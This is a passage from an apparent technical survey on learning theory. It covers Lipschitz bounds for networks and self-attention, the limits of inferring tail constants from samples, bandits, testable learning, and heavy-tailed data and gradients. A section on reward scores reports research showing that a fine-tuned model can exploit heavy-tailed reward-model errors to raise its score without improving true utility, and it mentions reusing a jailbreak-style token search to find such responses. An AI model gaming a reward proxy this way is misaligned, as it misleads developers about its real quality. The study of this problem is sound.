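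Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the law to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. But the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's scores may be a poor measure of how robust its decisions are, because multiplying every score by 10 makes the constant ten times larger without changing any decision. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, measure robustness instead by the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They show that, under isoperimetry, if a classifier from a finite class fits noisy labels, this average distance must be small unless the logarithm of the class size, which takes the place of p, is of order nd.

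### Composing layers

A given network's structure gives an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the two rules needed. The constant of a composition of two functions is at most the product of their constants, and the constant of their sum is at most the sum of their constants.

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The constant is 1 for ReLU, 1/4 for the sigmoid function, and 1/2 for *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Luo and colleagues correct earlier papers that gave a valid but loose bound of 1 for both sigmoid and softmax.

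The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants grows quickly with depth when those constants exceed 1. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of about 117, while fifty layers with a constant of 2 give about 10¹⁵. A *residual* layer adds its input to the output of a branch, so a branch with constant K gives the layer a constant of at most 1 + K. Fifty residual layers whose branches have a constant of 0.1 also give a bound of about 117.

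The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly exceed the network's true constant because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A large product therefore does not show that a network is sensitive to its input.

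The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants may be good enough for a covering argument even when it is loose. Bubeck and Sellke use it to bound how fast a network's output changes with its parameters, and the product enters their theorem only through a logarithm. But a bound on how much a small input change can alter the output is proportional to the product.

### Self-attention

The composition rule requires a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer, but *self-attention*, the central operation of a transformer (the architecture of most language models), has no such constant that holds for all inputs. Self-attention takes a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). For token i, it computes a score x_j·Ax_i for every token j, turns the scores into weights by softmax, and returns the weighted average of the vectors Vx_j, where A and V are matrices learned in training.

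Dot-product self-attention is not globally Lipschitz, as Kim and colleagues proved in 2021. Softmax is Lipschitz, but the attention scores are products of two inputs, so their slope grows with the size of the inputs. In a sequence of three one-dimensional tokens, 0, r and −r, with A = V = 1, the first token gives all three equal weight, and its output is 0. Increasing that token from 0 to a small number h raises the weight on r and lowers the weight on −r, and the output changes at the rate (1 + 2r²)/3. The rate is 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. Since r can be arbitrarily large, no Lipschitz constant works for every input. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) uses Kim and colleagues' result in its analysis.

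If every token vector has length at most r, self-attention is Lipschitz. Meyer and colleagues quote a bound by Castin and colleagues from 2024 for one attention head and m tokens:

√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²r⁴(4m + 1) + m),

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the largest factors by which the matrices stretch a vector. For large r, the bound grows as r²√m. They also quote a bound that doesn't depend on m but grows exponentially in r²:

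‖V‖·(1 + 3‖A‖r²)·exp(2‖A‖r²).

The table evaluates both with ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1.

| Maximum token length r | Tokens m | Bound that grows with m | Bound independent of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 39 | 30 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 387 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 3,470 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| 10 | 10,000 | 34,600 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

Castin and colleagues show that growth with √m is the correct rate up to a sequence length that increases exponentially with r². If A is the identity matrix, this length is about 70 billion tokens for r = 10, but only two tokens for r = 1.

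Transformers usually contain *layer normalization*, which subtracts the mean of a token vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Before any learned rescaling, the resulting vector has length at most √d, where d is now the number of coordinates. When layer normalization comes before self-attention, it keeps the inputs in a bounded ball, as the theorem requires. But with 768 coordinates, r is about 28, and the first bound is about 84,000 for 1,000 tokens.

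Layer normalization also has a Lipschitz constant. Dividing by a standard deviation near zero magnifies small changes without limit, so implementations add a small number to the variance. If that number is 0.00001, the constant can reach 316. Multiplying this by 84,000 gives about 27 million for one layer, and twelve such layers give a bound of about 10⁸⁹. Normalization therefore guarantees a finite constant, but the bound from the composition rule alone is too large to be useful.

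A finite vocabulary leads to a similar result. Meyer and colleagues point out that a model's possible inputs are finite in practice and therefore bounded. Any function on a finite set of distinct points is Lipschitz, with a constant equal to the largest ratio of output change to input distance. But that constant can be large. If two tokens have vectors 0.01 apart and exchanging them changes a score by 10, it is at least 1,000. It also can't be found by checking every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 tokens.

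The finite set also excludes inputs that do not correspond to any text. In *soft prompt tuning*, for example, an optimiser continuously adjusts some input vectors to improve performance on a task, and these vectors need not match any token in the vocabulary. A Lipschitz bound for these inputs requires a separate limit on their size, because the vocabulary does not restrict them.

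## What a sample can and cannot confirm

When neither the format of the data nor the construction of the model fixes a sub-Gaussian or Lipschitz constant, it cannot in general be estimated from a sample, because events too rare to appear in the sample can determine its value.

### Moving one millionth of the probability

Suppose we take any distribution with a mean of moderate size and move one millionth of its probability to the value 10,000,000. A sample of 10,000 values from the altered distribution has a 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%, chance of containing no values from the moved part, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from the original. Yet the mean has risen by about 10, the standard deviation is now at least about 10,000, and σ must be at least 1.9 million to satisfy the tail bound.

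Suppose a test of the claim that σ is at most 1 accepts samples from a standard Gaussian 95% of the time. It must then accept samples from the altered Gaussian at least 94% of the time, although the claim is wrong by a factor of nearly two million. A larger sample doesn't help, because the Gaussian can be altered to suit it. For a sample of 10 million values, the same calculation works if the altered Gaussian has one billionth of its probability at 10 billion. A sample also can't confirm an upper bound on the variance, which appears in the error bound for median-of-means.

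Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem about means. Zhu and Duchi (2026) restate it in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*. If a test of a one-sided hypothesis about the mean wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis is false, however far the true mean is from the hypothesis. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the version for confidence intervals. If outcomes are unbounded in both directions, an interval for the mean with guaranteed 95% coverage must contain any given number with probability at least 95%.

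*A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2020) points out that assuming all moments exist does not help. Assuming that the distribution is sub-Gaussian helps only if the assumption gives a numerical value for the constant, because a Gaussian mixed with one distant point is still sub-Gaussian with some constant.

Standard procedures fail in the same way. Suppose a variable equals 0.000001 with probability 0.999999 and −0.999999 otherwise, so its mean is exactly zero. In about 99% of samples of size 10,000, every value is 0.000001 and the standard deviation is zero. A t-test on any of these samples wrongly indicates a positive mean, an error that should occur in only 5% of samples.

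A sample can, however, confirm how often large values occur. If none of 10,000 losses exceeds 50, then with 95% confidence the probability of a loss above 50 is below 0.0003, but the data don't limit how large such a loss might be. A sample can also locate the median, because moving a millionth of the probability hardly shifts it. For a continuous distribution, the interval from the 4,902nd to the 5,099th of 10,000 sorted values contains the median with probability 95%, however heavy the tails are. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that no such interval exists for the mean, using a distribution with only two values, 0 and a number far from 0.

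If losses are nonnegative, a sample can give a lower confidence bound on their mean without any tail assumption. To test whether the mean is at most 1, fix a number t between 0 and 1 and multiply together the factors 1 − t + txᵢ for all n observations. If the mean is at most 1, so is the mean of the product, and by Markov's inequality the product reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. Zhu and Duchi prove that the threshold of 20 remains valid even if the analyst sees the data first and then picks the t that maximizes the product. A forecaster could use such a test to show that a predictor's risk is above some level, but showing that the risk is below some level still requires a bound from outside the sample.

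### Tests that assume a regular tail

Statisticians nevertheless test whether moments are finite. In *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality*, Sasaki and Wang (2020) take the k largest values of the quantity in question, subtract the smallest of these from each, and divide by the range of the k values. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, gives the approximate joint distribution of the rescaled values. This distribution depends on a single unknown parameter that determines whether the moment is finite, so they use a likelihood ratio test on that parameter to test finiteness.

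Sasaki and Wang apply the test to sales data from Dominick's, a chain of grocery stores. Analysts of such data often replace market shares of zero with a tiny positive number so that they can take logarithms. The test rejects the hypotheses that the first and second moments are finite for the resulting estimates, so the usual justification for those estimates and their standard errors fails.

The test takes a finite moment as its null hypothesis, so it can produce evidence against finiteness but cannot confirm it. It also assumes that the tail has a regular shape, close to a power law in the heavy-tailed case. Müller's robust t-test makes a similar assumption, which Müller calls "substantial" but considers reasonable because some assumption is unavoidable. The altered Gaussian above violates the regular-tail assumption because its tail is empty between the ordinary values and 10,000,000,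 but in 99% of samples the k largest values give no sign of the violation.

Even when the tail is exactly a power law, its index is hard to estimate from a few extreme values. The standard estimate from the k largest observations has a relative error of about 1/√k. With Müller's default of k = 8, the error is about 35%, so an index of 3 is hard to distinguish from one below 2, where the variance is infinite. Estimates of the tail index of gradient noise also rely on a power-law tail, but usually use many more observations.

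### Steep functions between the data points

Lipschitz constants pose a similar problem. Suppose we observe an unknown function of one feature, without noise, at 10,000 equally spaced points between 0 and 1. The steepest slope between any two observations is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The true constant could be much larger, because neighbouring points are 0.0001 apart and a spike of height 1 and width 0.00002 fits between them. Such a spike has a slope of 100,000 and changes none of the observations.

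A hidden spike distorts an average less than a hidden large loss does. The spike covers 0.002% of the inputs and changes the function's average by 0.00001, so it barely affects a predictor's average error. But it invalidates any claim about the worst case, such as a guarantee that small changes to an input never change the output much.

An upper bound requires a further assumption about smoothness. If the slope of the function is itself Lipschitz with constant β, and the points are h apart, then the Lipschitz constant is at most the largest observed slope plus βh/2. With β = 1,000 and h = 0.0001, the extra term is only 0.05. But β must be assumed or estimated, and estimating it from the same points raises the same problem one derivative higher. Keeping h small also requires a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension. If the labels are noisy, the observed slopes no longer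 give even a lower bound. With label noise of standard deviation 0.1, two observations 0.0001 apart typically show a slope of around 1,000 when the true function is flat.

Economists face this problem in regression discontinuity designs, which estimate the effect of a programme from a jump in outcomes at a cutoff. For example, if students below a certain test score attend summer school, the analyst looks for a jump in later performance at that score. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) explains that data cannot distinguish a jump from a very steep continuous function. A test for the jump therefore detects a real effect no more often than it reports a false one, unless the analyst bounds how fast outcomes can vary on either side of the cutoff.

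If no input repeats, a sample also cannot show that the labels are random, because some sufficiently steep function fits any set of labels exactly. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Suppose a class of predictors can fit N random examples exactly, and a method computes a lower bound on the lowest risk in the class that is valid with probability 1 − α for every distribution. From n examples, the method gives a bound above zero with probability at most α + n²/(2N). For n = 10,000 and N = 10 billion, the second term is 0.005.

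Held-out data can confirm the error rate of one fitted predictor, but it can't confirm that a rich class contains nothing better. To show that it can't, we can replace the whole population with N examples drawn from it. A sample of n from this finite population looks like a sample from the original unless some example appears twice, which has probability at most n²/(2N). But in the finite population, some predictor in the class has a risk of exactly zero.

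If a network's weights are known, its Lipschitz constant can be bounded from its formula. The composition rule gives an upper bound without any data, and slopes measured at particular inputs give lower bounds. These bounds apply only to the network, and the function that generated the labels may be much steeper.

### Bandits with the wrong σ

In the guarantees so far, a wrong σ makes the stated bound wrong but doesn't change the predictor. Some algorithms take σ as an input, so a wrong value also changes what they do.

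In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. The learner's *regret* is the expected reward it gives up by playing inferior arms. In round t, an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus of about σ√(2 ln t/N), where N is the number of times the learner has played that arm, and plays the arm with the highest score. If σ is correct, the regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to ln T.

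Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, analyse a two-armed bandit with Gaussian rewards when the algorithm assumes a standard deviation of σ but the true value is σ₀. The probability of playing the inferior arm more than x times falls roughly as x^(−σ²/σ₀²). If σ₀ is larger than σ, the expected number of plays of that arm over T rounds grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²). If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, this is T^0.75, or about 32,000 plays in a million rounds, ignoring constants, compared with 14 for ln T.

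An unlucky start on the better arm is enough to cause this. Suppose that after N plays its average is D below the mean of the inferior arm. The algorithm then keeps playing the inferior arm until the better arm's bonus reaches D, which happens at round exp(ND²/(2σ²)). If D is large compared with the difference between the arms, such a start has probability of about exp(−ND²/(2σ₀²)). If x is the number of rounds lost, this probability is about x to the power −σ²/σ₀².

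A correct σ only just avoids the problem. The probability that regret exceeds x then falls as 1/x, so regret is occasionally very large even though its average grows logarithmically. Correlation between successive rewards also breaks the guarantee. If each arm's rewards have a correlation of 0.5 from one play to the next, Fan and Glynn's bound implies that the number of inferior plays grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3), even with the correct standard deviation. Their remedy is to explore more. Multiplying σ² in the bonus by 1 + b changes the rate from 1/x to x^(−(1 + b)), which allows for a true variance up to 1 + b times the assumed one. This requires about 1 + b times as much exploration, and the user still has to choose b.

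Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) show in *Bandit algorithms* that an algorithm can do without σ, but only by giving up logarithmic regret. They call an algorithm consistent if its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem in a class. An algorithm that is consistent for all sub-Gaussian rewards, with no limit on σ, must have regret that grows faster than ln T on every problem with an inferior arm. The same is true for all bounded rewards if the bound is unknown. The proof uses the fact that a change to an arm's distribution can be too small to detect quickly and still raise the mean by any amount, for example by moving a millionth of the probability to a large enough reward.

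Their own algorithm replaces the constant in the bonus with a function f(t) that grows very slowly but without limit, which gives a regret of order f(T) ln T. The guarantee starts only when f(t) is large enough for the actual σ. A standard algorithm with known σ would use a constant a little above 2σ² instead of f(t). With f(t) = ln t, f(t) reaches 2σ² after about 3,000 rounds if σ is 2, but only after about 5 × 10²¹ rounds if σ is 5. Building a rough prior guess at σ into f shortens this wait if the guess is good, and the algorithm remains consistent even if the guess is bad.

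### Testing only what the learner needs

A more hopeful response is to test for less than the full distribution. Many learning algorithms have guarantees only for one input distribution, such as a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. No finite sample can confirm that inputs are Gaussian, because samples from a large enough finite set of Gaussian draws would look the same as samples from the Gaussian itself. Confirming that all strings of d bits are equally likely takes on the order of 2^(d/2) examples, or about 10¹⁵ for d = 100.

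Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, propose pairing the learner with a tester that checks the data first. This framework is now known as *testable learning*. The goal is *agnostic learning*, in which the labels can be arbitrary and the learner must return a predictor whose error rate is within ε of the best in a given class. The pair has to satisfy two conditions:

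- Soundness: for every distribution, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's predictor misses its target.
- Completeness: if the inputs really have the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

The tester may accept a distribution that is far from the assumed Gaussian, provided the learner succeeds on it.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main example is the class of *halfspaces*, which are linear classifiers with a threshold. A low-degree polynomial approximates any halfspace well on Gaussian inputs, so a learner can fit a polynomial by minimising absolute error and use it to classify. They prove that this approximation depends only on the low-degree moments of the inputs, which are averages of products of a few coordinates. The tester estimates these moments and compares them with the Gaussian values. Both the tester and the learner discard examples with very large coordinates,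 because the moments might otherwise be infinite.

The pair runs in time d to the power Õ(1/ε⁴), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari soon reduced the exponent to Õ(1/ε²), which matches the best known learner that assumes Gaussian data without testing. Testing therefore adds little to the running time, but the running time was already long. If the exponent were exactly 1/ε², the running time for ε = 0.1 and d = 10 would be 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

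The impossibility argument does not apply to error rates, because an error rate is an average of zeros and ones. Moving one millionth of the probability to a distant enough point can change a mean by any amount, but it changes the error rate of any classifier by at most one millionth. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) uses the *fooling distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the average values of f under the two, over all 0/1 functions f in a chosen class. If m examples are enough to bring the Rademacher complexity of the class under the assumed distribution down to ε/16, then about m examples, plus a term of order ln(1/δ)/ε², are enough to test whether the fooling distance is zero or above ε. The number of examples the test needs depends on how rich the class is, as it does in uniform convergence.

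For some rich classes, testing takes far more time than learning. A known algorithm learns convex sets on Gaussian inputs in time d to the power Õ(√d/ε⁴), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that every tester-learner pair for them needs time exponential in d. Monotone functions of d bits, whose value never falls when a bit changes from 0 to 1, can be learned in time 2 to the power Õ(√d/ε²), but a tester-learner pair again needs time exponential in d. At d = 10,000, ignoring constants, the two times for monotone functions are 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

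For convex sets, a finite population again shows why. Suppose the population consists of points drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian, each labeled by a coin toss, and the number of points is exponential in d with a small enough exponent. With high probability no point lies in the convex hull of the others, so the convex hull of the positive points contains no negative ones and classifies the whole population perfectly. A learner that sees a small fraction of the points can only guess the labels of the rest. The tester should therefore reject, but until a point repeats in the sample, the inputs look exactly like Gaussian data, which it must accept. This argument doesn't apply to halfspaces, which are too simple to fit random labels on so many points.

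### Certifying moments in every direction

Matching Gaussian moments is stricter than some learners need. Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, show that polynomials approximate smooth functions well under any sub-Gaussian distribution, even an unknown one, and use this to build a testable learner for sub-Gaussian data. For a function of one variable with a bounded derivative of some fixed order, the degree needed for error ε is at most polynomial in 1/ε under sub-Gaussian tails, but their bound is exponential in a power of 1/ε if the tails are only sub-exponential.

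Checking sub-Gaussian moments in high dimension is a computational problem as well as a statistical one. The k-th moment of v·x has to be small for every unit vector v, and finding the worst direction is computationally hard in general, even for k = 4. A *sum-of-squares certificate* avoids this search. If M|v|^k minus the average of (v·x)^k can be written as a sum of squared polynomials in v, then the difference is never negative, so the moment is at most M in every direction. For example, suppose x is equally likely to be (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) or (0, −√2). The average of (v·x)⁴ is 2v₁⁴ + 2v₂⁴, and 2|v|⁴ minus this average is (2v₁v₂)², so the fourth moment is at most 2 in every direction.

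A computer can search for such certificates in time polynomial in d for fixed k. It was unclear for some years whether every sub-Gaussian distribution had one, until Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel proved in 2024 that they all do, for every even k, with M at most (Ck)^(k/2) for a universal constant C when σ = 1. Efficient algorithms for tasks such as estimating a mean from partly corrupted data therefore work for all sub-Gaussian distributions. But a certificate computed from a sample applies only to that sample's moments up to order k, so it does not rule out a distant point that has probability one in a million under the distribution.

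Assumptions about label noise can be tested in the same way. In 2025, Goel, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan gave an efficient tester-learner pair for halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, assuming that each label is flipped with a probability that may depend on the input but stays below a limit less than 1/2. If the labels are pure coin tosses, learning is trivial because every classifier is equally good. The same paper shows that confirming that no halfspace does better still takes more than polynomial time under standard hardness assumptions.

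### Testers that can abstain

*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to *property testing*, the task of deciding whether a function has a given property or is far from every function that does, using as few evaluations of the function as possible. The tester may accept, reject or abstain. It must not abstain when the inputs have the assumed distribution, and any answer it gives must probably be correct for the actual distribution. A companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), treats linear classifiers.

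The table gives the number of evaluations and examples each approach needs for a fixed accuracy, omitting constants and logarithms. The assumed distribution is Gaussian for halfspaces and uniform over strings of d bits for the other two. A *conjunction* is a rule that requires certain bits to have certain values.

| Property | Distribution taken on trust | Tester may abstain | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
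| Conjunction | Constant | Constant | d^(1/3) |
| Halfspace | Constant | At most d^(2/3) | d |
| Monotone function | √d | Between 2^(d^(1/4)) and 2^(√d) | Exponential in d |

Guarding against a wrong assumption takes almost no extra resources when learning conjunctions but a great many when learning monotone functions, even though the tester only has to detect when its answer may be unreliable.

The companion paper also found that a small error in the assumed distribution can greatly increase the number of examples needed for testing. A tester that can only use random labelled examples needs about √d of them to test for a halfspace when the inputs are standard Gaussian with d features. If the inputs are still Gaussian, but their variance in different directions can be anywhere between 1 and 1.01, every such tester needs at least on the order of d^(2/3) examples once the required accuracy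 is fine enough. For a million features, ignoring constants, the number rises from 1,000 to at least 10,000.

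## Measured tails of data, reward scores and training gradients

Researchers can measure how often large values occur in a sample, but not what lies beyond the largest ones. They have used such measurements to argue that data, activations and gradient noise have heavy tails, and that reward scores do not. Much of the disagreement comes from which numbers they treat as draws from a single distribution.

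### Data and activations

In 2009, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested 24 data sets for which other researchers had proposed power laws, including city populations, forest fires, wars and links to websites. The usual evidence was a roughly straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, which many other distributions also produce. Clauset and colleagues fitted each power law by maximum likelihood to the data above a cutoff, which they chose to give the closest fit. They drew synthetic samples from the fitted power law, repeated the fitting on each sample, and rejected the power law if at most 10% of the samples fitted as badly as the real data.

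Seventeen of the 24 data sets passed the test. Passing means only that a power law is plausible, and alternatives such as the log-normal distribution often fitted about as well. The word counts in *Moby Dick* were the only data that a power law fitted well and clearly better than every alternative. Data that fail the test may still come from a distribution that is not sub-Gaussian. A log-normal variable, for example, has a tail that decays more slowly than any exponential, although all its moments are finite.

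Forest fires were among the seven failures. The best power law for the largest fires on US federal land has a tail index of about 1.2, which would give the burnt area infinite variance. A power law with an exponential cutoff fitted significantly better, and all its moments are finite. If a forecaster predicts the burnt area y, the absolute loss has the same kind of tail as y, so even with the cutoff it is sub-exponential rather than sub-Gaussian. Using the total area of the land as a bound would make the loss sub-Gaussian, but with an enormous constant.

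In 1999, Plerou and colleagues analysed stock returns using 40 million records for 1,000 US companies and a further 35 million daily records. Returns over periods from five minutes to about 16 days had a tail index of about 3, and returns over longer periods slowly approached a Gaussian. An index of 3 implies finite variance. In 1963, Mandelbrot had estimated an index of about 1.7 for cotton prices, which would imply infinite variance. If a model predicts returns, its absolute loss also has an index of 3. Squaring a variable halves its index, so the squared loss has an index of 1.5 and infinite variance, and its sample average converges at a rate of only about n^(−1/3).

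Word counts have a tail index of about 1 if each distinct word is one observation. But the examples in a language model's training data are occurrences of words, and their loss can have thin tails. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 words, the r-th most common word has probability proportional to 1/r, and a predictor always outputs these probabilities. Its log loss ranges from 2.4 for the most common word to 13.3 for the rarest, so σ is at most 5.4 by Hoeffding's lemma.

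Rare words have a larger effect on gradients. Suppose the model's output layer has one bias for each word. The gradient of the log loss with respect to a word's bias is the predicted probability of that word, minus 1 if the word occurs. If a word occurs once in 100,000 words and the model predicts its probability correctly, this gradient has a standard deviation of 0.0032. Its sub-Gaussian constant, by the Kearns–Saul formula, is 0.21, which is 66 times the standard deviation.

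Activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next, can also include extreme values. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues found that in language models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, a handful of coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than the rest, in every layer. Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that a few individual activations can be 100,000 times larger than others, and that these large values barely change with the input.

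A histogram of all the activations in such a model has a very long tail. But a coordinate that equals 2,000 for every input has a standard deviation and a sub-Gaussian constant of zero, because both depend on variation rather than size. The size does affect the gradients, because the gradient of a weight is the product of its input activation and an error signal from later layers. A huge constant activation therefore makes the gradient noise of the weights that multiply it far larger than that of their neighbours.

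### Reward scores

Developers often fine-tune a language model to maximise the score of a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The score equals the true utility of a response plus some error, so maximising it may favour responses with large errors. To limit this, developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the score, a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model's distribution of responses from the original model's. In 2024, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed that how well the penalty prevents this depends on the tail of the error distribution.

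The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since the reward is utility plus error, this factor is exp(utility/β) times exp(error/β). If utility and error are independent under the original model, they remain independent under the new one, and the distribution of utility shifts towards higher values. A weaker penalty (smaller β) then raises the mean utility, as long as utility varies. For example, if both are standard Gaussian and β = 1/2, the mean utility and the mean error each rise by 2, so the mean reward rises by 4, twice the improvement in utility.

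This argument holds only if the mean of exp(error/β) is finite. For sub-Gaussian errors it is finite for every β. For an exponential tail exp(−t), it is finite only when β is above 1, and for a heavy tail it is infinite however strong the penalty is. There is then no best policy, because a model can raise its mean reward without limit with almost no increase in divergence.

Suppose the error has a power-law tail, exceeding t with probability t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. One response in 10¹⁸ has an error above a million. A policy that gives these responses a total probability of 0.0001 raises the mean error from 1.5 to about 150, with a KL divergence of only 0.003. If error and utility are independent, the mean utility stays the same. For a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits the rise in the mean at this divergence to 0.08.

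Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that increasing the reward will increase utility when utility depends on the error. Suppose a reward model overrates long responses, and utility equals minus half the error. The reward, which is utility plus error, is then half the error, so any policy that increases the mean reward lowers the mean utility, even if utility and error are both Gaussian.

To find out which case applies to existing reward models, Kwa and colleagues needed responses too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. They adapted accelerated coordinate gradient, a method for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training. It uses gradients to propose replacements for individual tokens and keeps those that raise the score.

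An extreme score is dangerous only if it is high relative to how improbable the response is. Moving probability π to a response with original probability exp(−k) and score S adds about πS to the mean reward and about πk to the divergence. With a heavy tail, S/k grows without limit as a search reaches rarer responses. Kwa and colleagues judged the scores they found consistent with light tails but warned that future sources of reward might have heavy-tailed errors.

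There are finitely many responses of a given length, so their scores are bounded and no reward model has a heavy tail in the strict sense. In practice, the maximum value of S/k matters, and a search gives only a lower bound on it because a better search might find a higher score.

### The α-stable model of gradient noise

In SGD, a mini-batch gradient is an average over many examples, so theorists often use the central limit theorem to justify assuming that its noise is Gaussian. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the noise is too heavy-tailed for the theorem to apply.

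They modelled each coordinate of the noise as a symmetric *α-stable* variable, which means that the sum of K independent copies has the same distribution as one copy multiplied by K^(1/α). The variable is Gaussian when α = 2, and for α below 2 it has a power-law tail with index α and therefore infinite variance. Averages of other variables with such a tail approach an α-stable distribution, just as averages of finite-variance variables approach a Gaussian.

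The distinction between Gaussian and α-stable noise matters for a popular explanation of why SGD finds predictors that generalize well. The explanation is that SGD settles in wide valleys of the loss, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. If SGD behaves like a continuous process with small Gaussian noise of size ε, it takes a time of order exp(2H/ε²) to climb out of a valley of depth H. With α-stable noise, it can jump out in a time of order ε^(−α), which depends on the valley's width but not its depth. In an example with two valleys, Şimşekli and colleagues show that the process with α-stable noise spends 2^α times as long in a valley that is twice as wide.

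To estimate α, they used a method based on the defining property. It takes a list of numbers X, divides it into groups of K₁, and adds up each group to get sums Y. If the numbers are independent and α-stable, ln|Y| is on average larger than ln|X| by (ln K₁)/α, so the estimate α̂ satisfies

1/α̂ = (mean of ln|Y| − mean of ln|X|)/ln K₁.

Every 100 training steps, they divided the training set into mini-batches and computed the gradient noise of each. They put the noise coordinates from all the mini-batches into one list and set K₁ close to the square root of its length.

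Şimşekli and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and up to 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Late in training, α̂ was between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for AlexNets large enough to perform well. On MNIST, α̂ fell as the networks grew. Larger mini-batches did not raise α̂, which the researchers took as evidence against the Gaussian assumption.

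In a longer version of the work, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019) corrected a histogram from the first paper that had combined the lengths of noise vectors from all of training. Separate histograms for the first and last steps look nearly Gaussian at the start and heavy-tailed at the end.

The longer paper also tests whether the noise is α-stable. The test divides the list into three equal parts, adds two of them term by term, and compares α̂ for these sums with α̂ for the third part. It then repeats this with four parts, adding three. For α-stable noise, the estimates should match. On MNIST they always agreed to within the chosen threshold of 0.05. On CIFAR-10 they sometimes differed by more, and some hidden layers were far from α-stable, but Şimşekli and colleagues considered the excess over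 the threshold for the whole network small enough to keep the α-stable model.

### Gaussian noise with a low estimated index

In 2021, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama objected that combining the coordinates in one list assumes they all have the same distribution. If their variances differ, Gaussian noise can look heavy-tailed.

The size of this effect follows from the formula. Suppose coordinate j has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation sⱼ, and each group contains the same mix of standard deviations. The sum of a group is then Gaussian with standard deviation √K₁ times the root mean square of the sⱼ. The mean of ln|X|, on the other hand, depends on their geometric mean, so

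1/α̂ = 1/2 + ln(root mean square of sⱼ / geometric mean of sⱼ)/ln K₁.

If all the standard deviations are equal, the logarithm is zero and α̂ is 2. If half the weights have noise with standard deviation 1 and the other half have noise with standard deviation 0.001, the root mean square is 0.71 and the geometric mean is 0.032. With K₁ = 10,000, α̂ is then 1.19, which is within the range for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, even though every coordinate is exactly Gaussian.

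The next table gives α̂ for this and four other kinds of noise, again with K₁ = 10,000.

| Noise | Estimate α̂ |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian, all standard deviations 1 | 2.00 |
| Independent Gaussian, half 1 and half 0.001 | 1.19 |
| Independent Gaussian, half 1 and half 0.000001 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian, all standard deviations 1, every pair with correlation 0.01 | 1.33 |
| Independent power law with tail t⁻³ and random signs | 2.20 |

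Reducing the gradient noise a thousandfold in the half of the weights where it is smallest lowers α̂ from 1.19 to 0.82, even though the large values don't change. A network in which many weights receive almost no gradient could therefore have a very low α̂. Correlation between coordinates has a similar effect because correlated values add up instead of cancelling. The coordinates of a mini-batch gradient can be correlated because they all depend on the same examples.

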